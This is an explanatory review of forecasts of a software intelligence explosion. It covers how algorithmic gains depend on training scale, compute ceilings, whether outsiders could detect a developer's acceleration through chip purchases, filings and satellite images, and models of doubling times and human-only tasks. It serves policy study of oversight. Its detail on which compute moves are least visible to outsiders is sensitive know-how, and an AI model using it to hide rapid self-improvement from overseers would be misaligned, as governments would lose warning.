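The usual measurements overstate researchers' contribution if a few algorithms yield larger gains as training runs grow. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then built larger models without improving anything else, each year's models would have beaten LSTMs by a wider margin. Anyone measuring efficiency against LSTMs would have reported steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of growing models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

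Most published estimates can't separate the two sources of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether that rate depended on the size of the run, so they assumed it did not. Using the first version of Gundlach's figures, Tillman calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it actually did, but only every 13 months if runs stayed at a small fixed size. Almost all of the progress at the fixed size came from the switch to Transformers.

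Forecasts of an explosion typically use past progress to estimate how much progress a given amount of research effort will yield. If larger training runs produced much of that past progress, multiplying the researchers on a fixed stock of chips would yield less than the forecasts assume. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration of the loop does not account for this problem.

### When capability stops at the training budget

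In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show how severe the limit could be. Forecasters usually suppose that

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling A then always doubles capability. The appendix replaces this with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose that T is 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 raises capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing, because T is now the smaller number and capability is stuck at T squared. The ceiling in the CES formula limits the pace of research, whereas this one limits capability itself, so a company would hit it no matter how many AI researchers it ran.

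The limit might not protect a government for long. In the example, the company has algorithms of quality 1,000 that it cannot fully use. If it doubles its training compute to 200, capability rises fourfold, to 40,000. A loop that had stalled for lack of compute could therefore produce a sudden advance when new chips arrived.

Cunningham and colleagues offer the formula as an extreme case, and the measured effects are less extreme. In the LSTM and Transformer experiments, the better method gave some benefit at every size tested. No one knows whether today's developers are near the point where T becomes the smaller number. If they are far below it, AI researchers could improve algorithms for a long time before the limit mattered.

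### Getting more from the same chips

Frontier developers already have very large amounts of compute, which weakens the argument considerably. The gains in the table depend on the size of a run, not on whether runs are still growing. If AI researchers discovered an improvement as large as the Transformer tomorrow, a frontier developer could use it at full scale in its next training run. Gundlach's results show that such discoveries have been rare, but they don't show that one would be of little use to a company with a very large, fixed stock of chips.

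Tillman goes further and argues that dependence on scale could make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may make useful some algorithms that were useless before, so a loop that started after another large build-out might have more to discover than past progress suggests. This is speculative, but it means slow progress at small scale is only weak evidence that progress would be slow at large scale.

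A company can also make its training runs larger without buying more chips. Final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the company could in principle have made its largest run almost ten times larger with the chips it had. With the exponents in the table, that would multiply the new method's advantage by up to 2.4. But it would take chips from experiments and other research, worsening the shortage there. The company could instead run the same chips for longer, which would slow the loop.

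AI researchers might also look for different algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found methods that favour large runs because developers expected runs to keep growing. Developers had little reason to look for methods that would make ever better use of a fixed budget. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware would have a reason to look for such methods, and might find ways to get more from small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

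Ho is doubtful, and asks why researchers have not already found such methods if they exist. Lack of incentive is only a partial answer, since universities have long had to work with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the innovations they tested improved small models only 7.9-fold in total, but they mostly tested methods that became standard in large models. A technique that helped only small models would probably have dropped out of use, so the results are weak evidence of how much a determined search for small-scale methods could find.

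### What the pretraining evidence leaves out

All these experiments measure pretraining, and Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only up to 2023. They ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than the algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) contrasts Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with the later Chinese model Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions.

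Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training every combination of seven model designs and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of a fixed, fairly small size, training was 12 times as efficient with the newest dataset as with the oldest, and 3.7 times as efficient with the newest design. Changing both improved efficiency by about 57% a year. So progress continued at fixed compute, and most of it came from work that AI systems might do well, such as filtering a dataset in many ways and testing which version trains the best model.

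These gains may not carry over to frontier models. Patel and Han point out that a large model has room to learn from mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small one. Tillman cites a study in which the benefit of filtering disappears with enough compute. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web archive, and developers can improve a selection only so far. They would eventually need new data, which AI systems might generate themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

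The largest omission is post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into a useful one. It includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason step by step. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, at least on some science and mathematics tests. Outsiders can't measure the trend because companies publish so little about their post-training compute. Tillman expects these methods to depend on scale too, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from its successes, and small models often fail. But no study has measured how the gain changes with compute.

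Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. This improvement is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of the kind in the appendix, and he thinks better data explains it more easily than scale does. But it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so developers could run more experiments and generate more data even if their largest training runs grew slowly.

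Ho estimates in his review that software is improving about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Many forecasts assume threefold, and the higher figure makes an explosion look more likely. But those forecasts also ignore the contribution of larger training runs, and accounting for it makes an explosion look less likely. On balance, the evidence of scale-dependence led Ho to lower his estimate of the chance of an explosion. He gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is within Davidson's range of 10–40% for a similar event.

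The same evidence changes the case for limiting the size of training runs. Better algorithms would still erode a cap, but Tillman argues that it would hold for longer if most progress depends on scale, and that governments would then have less need to restrict research into algorithms. One proposed treaty would set the cap at 10^24 operations, which is far more than Gundlach and colleagues used in any experiment and enough for another discovery like the Transformer to produce large gains. Such a cap might stay effective for years and then weaken suddenly after a discovery of that kind.

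## Would a developer short of compute have to buy chips in plain view?

A developer whose AI researchers were waiting for chips, or whose best algorithms needed larger training runs, would want more compute. Buying it would involve chip makers, builders, power companies, lenders and local officials, and some of them publish what they know. A compute limit might therefore make an acceleration visible to outsiders, unless the developer can get chips more quietly or its order looks like everyone else's.

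### The trail of a purchase

Anthropic has disclosed its compute commitments in unusual detail. A company must publish a prospectus, the S-1, before it sells shares to the American public, and Anthropic's appeared on 26 October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports commitments of at least $542 billion for future compute and infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, includes chip leases and reports as much as $750 billion. The totals differ because the filing's measures overlap, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

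The growth in Anthropic's commitments is clearer than their total. Between the end of 2025 and 30 June 2026, its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and leases it had signed but not yet started rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion.

In the same six months, Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment. Cloud companies, landlords and chip lessors pay for most of its buildings and hardware, so much of the evidence is in their accounts. For instance, SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The chip maker Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers. Epoch AI concludes in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that this was very likely OpenAI,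 which describes itself in those words.

Power and borrowing leave records too. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, and some of its planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators, which need air-quality permits. The cloud companies that build for AI developers also increasingly depend on outside money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than their operating cash flow have to draw on savings or raise money, and those that sell bonds to the public must publish details of their finances.

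These records can arrive late, though. The public learned Anthropic's June totals almost four months later, and only because the company wanted to sell shares. A private company doesn't have to publish such figures.

### What satellites and permits can show

Buildings are harder to keep private than contracts. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track AI data centres, which need so much cooling that the equipment usually stands outside. Its analysts count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the units can remove, then work out the site's power and roughly how many chips it could hold. They check the result against permits for backup diesel generators. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of each building's power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts.

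Satellite images can also expose misleading announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between what companies had announced and what was happening at the sites.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Analysts can easily miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together may hold a lot of capacity. One of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Even when analysts know a site's exact capacity, they may not know which company uses it or how much that company rents, because such contracts are often secret. Images also cannot show whether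 the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to test new algorithms.

Estimates for whole companies are also rough. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 1.25 million and 2.19 million. The top of that range is about a quarter above the central estimate, even though OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its electric power capacity over time. For Google DeepMind, the range runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. An outsider relying on these estimates would notice if a developer's computing power tripled, but could easily miss an increase of a quarter.

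### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer may not need to buy chips, because those that serve customers can often run experiments instead. Suppose research uses a quarter of a company's chips and customers use the rest. If the company moves half of all its chips from customers to research, the research share rises from 25% to 75%. Experiment compute triples if its share of research compute stays the same. The ceiling in the CES formula is proportional to experiment compute, so with a at 0.5 and rho at −0.4, it also triples, from 5.7 to 17 times today's pace. A company with a thousand times today's cognitive labour would speed up from 4.9 to 13 times today's pace.

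A company with OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would have needed to build another 0.95 gigawatts to add the same research capacity. That would cost about $36 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Moving existing chips from serving customers to research requires no purchase, but it leaves customers with a third of the capacity they had.

Leading developers have less room to do this than the example suggests, because they already give research far more than a quarter of their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Using press reports, it estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research that year and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most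 of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third went to serving customers, and Kahn puts that cost at $2.4 billion.

| Developer and period | Serving customers | Research and training | Growth in research compute if every chip moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 75% | 25% | 4 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% | 2 times |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | About 60% | 1.7 times |
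| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About 27% | Up to 73% | About 1.4 times |

The percentages for Anthropic are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of chips. Postponing final training runs would free few additional chips for experiments, because Denain and Wu found that those runs take a small share of research spending. On these figures, OpenAI could have doubled its research compute by stopping service to its customers, but any further increase would have had to come from outside the company.

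Companies that own large fleets of chips have more compute in reserve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 and guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half. The rest ran Google's cloud business and services such as recommendation systems. Google could therefore more than double DeepMind's compute through internal transfers. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could take back the chips it rents to Anthropic. Either company can end their agreement on 90 days' notice, so at least Anthropic would know.

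### How freely chips can move

OpenAI has disclosed two examples of moving chips quickly from one use to another. The first came with the release of *GPT‑5.6* (2026) in July, when OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold over six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI did not publish the starting or final figure. The share could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

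In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI cautioned that its adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress, and the growth may have left less compute for experiments. Still, research chips took on new work within months, and outsiders knew about it only because OpenAI told them.

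In the other example, OpenAI reassigned chips within a week. In August 2026 it placed new security restrictions on work with Astra, then its latest model. The following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI analysed. Extra work on other models offset about 85% of the decline, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). However, these chips moved between research projects, which is probably easier than moving chips away from paying customers.

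Developers may not control all the chips that serve their customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that these services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic may be unable to move that compute to research.

Money is probably a tighter constraint. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If it had halved the compute serving customers and lost half its revenue, the remaining $8.1 billion or so would not have covered its compute bill, and its research compute would have grown by only about 18%. Anthropic also owes much of its future compute spending whether or not its customers stay, and it told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet those commitments. A developer that expected an intelligence explosion might accept such losses for a few months, but it would need investors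 willing to cover them, and its customers would notice the poorer service.

### One more order in a boom

A developer that did order more chips might not stand out. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Worldwide capital spending on AI was heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, twice its share before the AI boom. The largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

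A chip order is informative only if a developer in an acceleration is much more likely to place it than a developer that is just growing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has begun to accelerate, and that an accelerating company would place a huge order 90% of the time. In a quiet market, where an ordinary company would do so 10% of the time, the order raises the observer's estimate to 50%. In a boom, where an ordinary company would do so 80% of the time, the order raises it only to 11%.

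Anthropic's compute commitments, for example, grew about fivefold in six months, which a sudden need for experiment compute could explain. But customer demand could also explain it, since the company's first-half revenue had grown 14-fold in a year and it says that customers want more compute than it has. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply across the industry. Any large developer therefore has an ordinary reason to buy as many chips as it can.

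The boom may also remove the compute shortage that would otherwise force a developer to make an unusual purchase. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, can raise its CES ceiling fourfold a year by giving research a constant share of that compute. The resulting explosion would not strictly be software-only, but the chip purchases would look ordinary to outsiders.

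Accounts that separate spending on research from spending on serving customers reveal more than a total does. If a company's research spending rose sharply while its revenue stayed flat, customer demand could not explain the increase. But a single figure for research can cover experiments, training runs and the cost of running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and AI labour as one of the biggest unknowns.

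Chip orders could become easier to interpret within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow partly by taking capacity from others. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a 20% share and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80% within five years. They could then keep quadrupling their compute each year only if capital spending more than doubled annually. At that point, a developer that needed much more compute than its rivals would have trouble buying the chips unnoticed.

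### How long new chips take to arrive

Even if nobody understood what an order was for, the developer would have to wait for the chips. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's data, gives construction times for AI data centers of just over one year to about 3.6 years. Anthropic arranges most of its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, though other ways of getting compute are much faster.

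| Way of getting compute | Time until usable | Outsiders likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Move chips between research projects | About a week at OpenAI | None |
| Take back chips from a tenant | Up to 90 days at SpaceX | The tenant |
| Rent an existing data centre | Within about two months at SpaceX | The owner and its investors |
| Install new chips in a finished building | Weeks to three months after delivery | Suppliers and lenders |
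| Order compute in advance | 12 to 18 months at Anthropic | Suppliers, lenders and investors |
| Build a data centre | About 1 to 3.6 years | Neighbours, permit offices and satellite analysts |

The fastest ways to get more compute are also the least visible. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install chips in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Anthropic takes advantage of short installation times by securing buildings early and ordering the chips later. A satellite analyst might see a building go up long before anyone outside knew what would go into it.

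Renting can also solve an urgent shortage. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX made the capacity available in stages during May and June. The deal appeared in SpaceX's filing, but it involved no new building that satellite images could show. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. Its revenue for each dollar of compute spending fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly for that reason. Investors could see the effect in the accounts only after the quarter ended.

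These routes can supply only a limited amount of compute. Colossus 1 equals about a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, and a developer that wanted ten times its existing compute could not get it by renting a few such sites. It would need new buildings and years of chip deliveries. A developer that needed only twice its research compute might avoid most of that delay.

A developer may already have new compute on the way when it runs short. The leases that Anthropic had signed by June 2026 start between 2026 and 2028, and a developer in its position could give more of that new capacity to research. Its AI researchers would also keep working while it waited for more chips. If they could sustain the ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace, they would make about eight and a half years' worth of today's progress during an 18-month wait.

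## How many months would the acceleration take?

A company whose pace has hit a ceiling and stays there makes eight and a half years' worth of progress in 18 months. Without a ceiling, the pace could keep changing after full automation, and four quantities mainly determine how. The initial speed-up is the jump in pace when AI systems take over the last of the research. The returns to software research, r, determine whether the pace then rises or falls. The distance to the limits of software determines how long a rise can last, since no algorithm will make a pocket calculator reason like an expert. Finally, researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and the amount of duplication determines how much the pace increases when the workforce grows.

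### Doublings that shorten and doublings that lengthen

Eth and Davidson (2025) explain r with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the easy ideas are then gone and the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer because the work triples while the workforce only doubles.

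Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and so on, and efficiency in the toy model reaches infinity after 8 months.

Outside the toy model, software counts as having doubled when the same chips yield twice as much research, whether from more AI researchers or from better ones. The parameter r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so the pace holds steady. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days when r is 0.7, and 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days when r is 3.

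These sequences assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Davidson and Thomas Houlden drop that assumption in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their model, p is the number of times the pace doubles when cognitive labour doubles, and each doubling of software takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Their middle estimate of p is 0.3. They lower it from 1 to 0.6 to account for duplicated effort, then halve it because they attribute half of software progress to experiment compute.

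The table shows how many months ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took one month and r stayed constant.

| r | No losses (p = 1) | Middle estimate of losses (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 53 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 5.8 |

Losses slow an acceleration because extra AI researchers add less. They also make a fade gentler, because estimates of r come from past data that already reflect the losses. If extra researchers added little in the past and software still improved, ideas must have been getting harder to find only slowly. With p at 0.3, the acceleration takes 6 months in a strong explosion and 15 months in a clear fade.

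An r below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a manageable first year. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software would double about 30 times in the first year, which they equate to five years of progress at today's rate. The second year would bring about 1.5 years' worth and the third about one.

### Estimating r from past research

For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson roughly estimate r by dividing the median efficiency gain, 28% a year, by the growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year. This gives an r of 4, but they warn that the figure is especially uncertain.

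A more careful analysis by Epoch AI puts r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After adjusting upward for post-training and for capability gains that efficiency figures don't measure, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at about 1 to 4.

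Eth and Davidson then halve their estimate, to between 0.5 and 2, because growing compute may account for some of the past progress. The threshold of 1 now falls in the middle of the range instead of at the bottom. They put the chance of an explosion at 30–60% if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened.

Chan and colleagues use newer central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared. These estimates also use historical data from years when compute was growing quickly. Halving them would put the whole range below 1, but counting the post-training gains that such data tend to miss would raise it again.

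Forethought's middle estimate of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. Forethought starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and raises it to 2.8 for better capabilities, then to 4 for post-training. It lowers the figure to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only at new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because some of the best ideas would be gone by the time AI took over. Each of these five adjustments is proportionally larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The data are compatible with either acceleration or a fade, and the middle estimate only slightly favours acceleration.

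### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Houlden combine the four quantities in a simulation. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. The simulation holds compute constant from then on. It runs many times, each time drawing a random value for each quantity from the ranges below and recording how fast progress becomes.

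| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' direct estimates imply software progress about 10 times as fast as today. Their answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and better small experiments, imply progress 28 times as fast. A simple economic model gives a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 8 to be cautious.

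In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. At least three years of progress fit into four months in 41% of the runs, and at least ten years did in 12%. Forethought rounds the yearly figures to 60% and 20% and warns readers not to trust the exact numbers. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from software and hardware combined. Software supplied about half of that progress, so fitting three years into one requires software to advance six times as fast as it has recently.

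The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the yearly results. If r were exactly 1 in every run and the limits never mattered, the pace would jump once and then stay constant. Fitting three years of progress into one would then require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and fitting in ten years would require at least 20. Given the range in the table, 60% of runs would reach the first threshold and 17% the second, almost the same as the published shares. The headline figures therefore mostly reflect a guess about the size of the first jump. Over four months, however, a constant pace would produce three years of progress in only 21% of runs and ten years in none, so the loop accounts for much of the risk of a very sudden advance.

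The simulation also makes r fall as software approaches its limits. At the middle values, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, which is just under two years' worth of progress. A typical acceleration would be short, and most of the later progress would come while the pace was slowing.

The range for the limits is the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much less efficiently the first fully automated researchers would learn than people do, then list ways to improve on the human brain. For the brain's basic learning algorithm they suggest a gain of "maybe 3-30X", but nothing in their analysis rules out 300 or 3 million. Critics reasonably object that the resulting range is too narrow. The listed gains add up to as much as 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, but Davidson and Houlden capped the range at 10 because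 14 seemed extreme and some gains might overlap. Raising the cap to 16 adds roughly ten percentage points to the chance of ten years of progress in one year. It hardly changes the chance of three years of progress in one, which depends mostly on the initial speed-up.

The simulation holds compute constant, which understates the speed because developers would probably keep receiving new chips. But it overstates the speed by setting sigma at 1, which removes any compute ceiling, and by assuming that nobody stops the loop to check safety or legal risks.

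Professional forecasters seem more doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they estimated the chance that the progress made from 2018 to 2024 could recur within two years, a threefold speed-up. Their estimate was 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. Those scenarios fall short of full automation, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other, but the gap between them is large.

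### Waiting for the next model

Better software doesn't improve the AI researchers until the company uses it to make new ones. Training a model from scratch currently takes three months or more. If training always took that long, a company could produce only about four generations of models a year.

Eth and Davidson reply that the company could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Davidson separately estimates that retraining would multiply the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI by one to three, so a transition that would otherwise take six months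 might take up to 18.

Adding retraining to the Forethought simulation barely changed its results. However, that version assumes that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and that each halving uses up only one doubling of software. It leaves out the case that would matter most, in which training stops getting shorter.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time needed to complete one round of the feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so capabilities can't become infinite in that period, however large the gain from each round. They could become infinite only if generation times shrank towards zero quickly enough.

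Suppose the first run takes three months and each later one is 25% shorter. With no minimum run length, an unlimited number of generations would fit into the first 12 months. If every run takes at least one month, only seven fit. The minimum rules out an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, but if each generation made the software twice as good, it would still improve 128-fold in a year.

Ord thinks generation times likely have a minimum. He expects growth to speed up while generation times shrink, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they stop shrinking, and finally level off. He warns against taking much comfort from this, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Developers already know their generation times, and Ord suggests requiring them to report those for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

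A company could avoid some of the wait by improving a model it already has. Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding take far less time than a new pretraining run. Eth and Davidson rely on such methods to sustain progress, while Ord doubts the gains would last. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffolding would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model never changed. Chan and colleagues say nobody has direct evidence on how much progress these methods can produce.

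### Friction in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI models will become central to building their successors but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. He argues that a runaway needs a closed loop in which models build models, gains that grow from one round to the next, and no loss of efficiency. In his view, friction will undermine all three. The more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more of their work will be repetition and waste. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

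Defenders of the explosion hypothesis can answer that their models already include both effects, since waste among parallel researchers lowers p and growing difficulty lowers r. To show that progress would be roughly linear, Lambert would need evidence that p and r are lower than estimated. Allen's main evidence was a long decline in patents per thousand people. Data on AI software are more relevant, though noisy.

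"Linear" is also ambiguous, because progress that is linear on one reasonable scale can be explosive on another. Ord points out that chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Lambert's objection about the kind of research AI can automate is harder to answer. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, but a lower loss may not make a model more useful. The best human researchers get many ideas to work together. In post-training, Lambert writes, more than 90% of the challenge is in the last 1–3% of performance, which a developer must gain without making the model worse at other things. Most estimates of r measure efficiency at a fixed task, so they may not reflect this difficulty at all.

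The evidence on broader research skills is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed. They also cite an automated pipeline that chose its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If Lambert is right, AI would soon make the measurable parts of research very fast, but the other parts would limit the overall speed.

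### Tasks that only people can do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, puts that idea into a formula. It divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour on the first group, research capacity could not exceed

today's human capacity × (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − sigma))

Sigma measures how easily one research task can make up for another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. The table lists the resulting ceilings as multiples of what the human staff could achieve alone.

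| Share of tasks AI can do | Sigma = 0.61 | Sigma = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 370 | 10 |
| 99% | 130,000 | 100 |

The ceiling rises partly because people move to the tasks AI can't yet do. Eth and Davidson note that once AI can do 95% of the work, the same human staff can put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%.

Tasks that only humans can do would stop an acceleration if their share shrank too slowly. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

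On these figures, people are probably not the main obstacle. In Tadepalli's own simulation, the human-only share shrank fast enough to sustain an acceleration in 85% of draws. The efficiency of AI labour improved fast enough in only 56%, and both conditions held in 49%. He considers the data too weak and too old to treat 49% as the probability of an explosion. His central estimate of the returns for efficiency is 1.07, again barely above the threshold.

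The weak point of Tadepalli's model is its assumption that length determines a task's difficulty, so that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. An expert might take an hour to decide which of several conflicting goals to favour, and a system that can finish a week of coding might still be unable to make that decision. A few tasks of this kind could still require humans for years while the time horizon kept growing.

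Progress might still be very fast even if people permanently kept some of the research tasks. If they kept 1% of the tasks and no task could make up for another, research capacity could still grow a hundredfold. Using the Forethought simulation's allowance for duplicated effort, progress would be about 16 times as fast as with people alone. The staff would also have to keep up with AI systems that finished everything else almost immediately, and a company in a race might prefer to let AI do their tasks badly.

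### The time before full automation

Except in Tadepalli's model, these estimates count the months from full automation. Warning is easier to get before then, while people still do part of the work and companies can measure how much. Chan and colleagues report one such measurement from Anthropic. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work while people gave only broad oversight, and by August it did 26%. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

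A government could have years of warning and still face an abrupt acceleration. In another version of the Forethought simulation, the speed-up from AI builds over five years. In 32% of runs, at least ten years of progress fit into one year, compared with 18% in the main version. The share is probably higher because this version starts earlier, when more discoveries remain, and so uses more favourable values of r and a greater distance to the limits.

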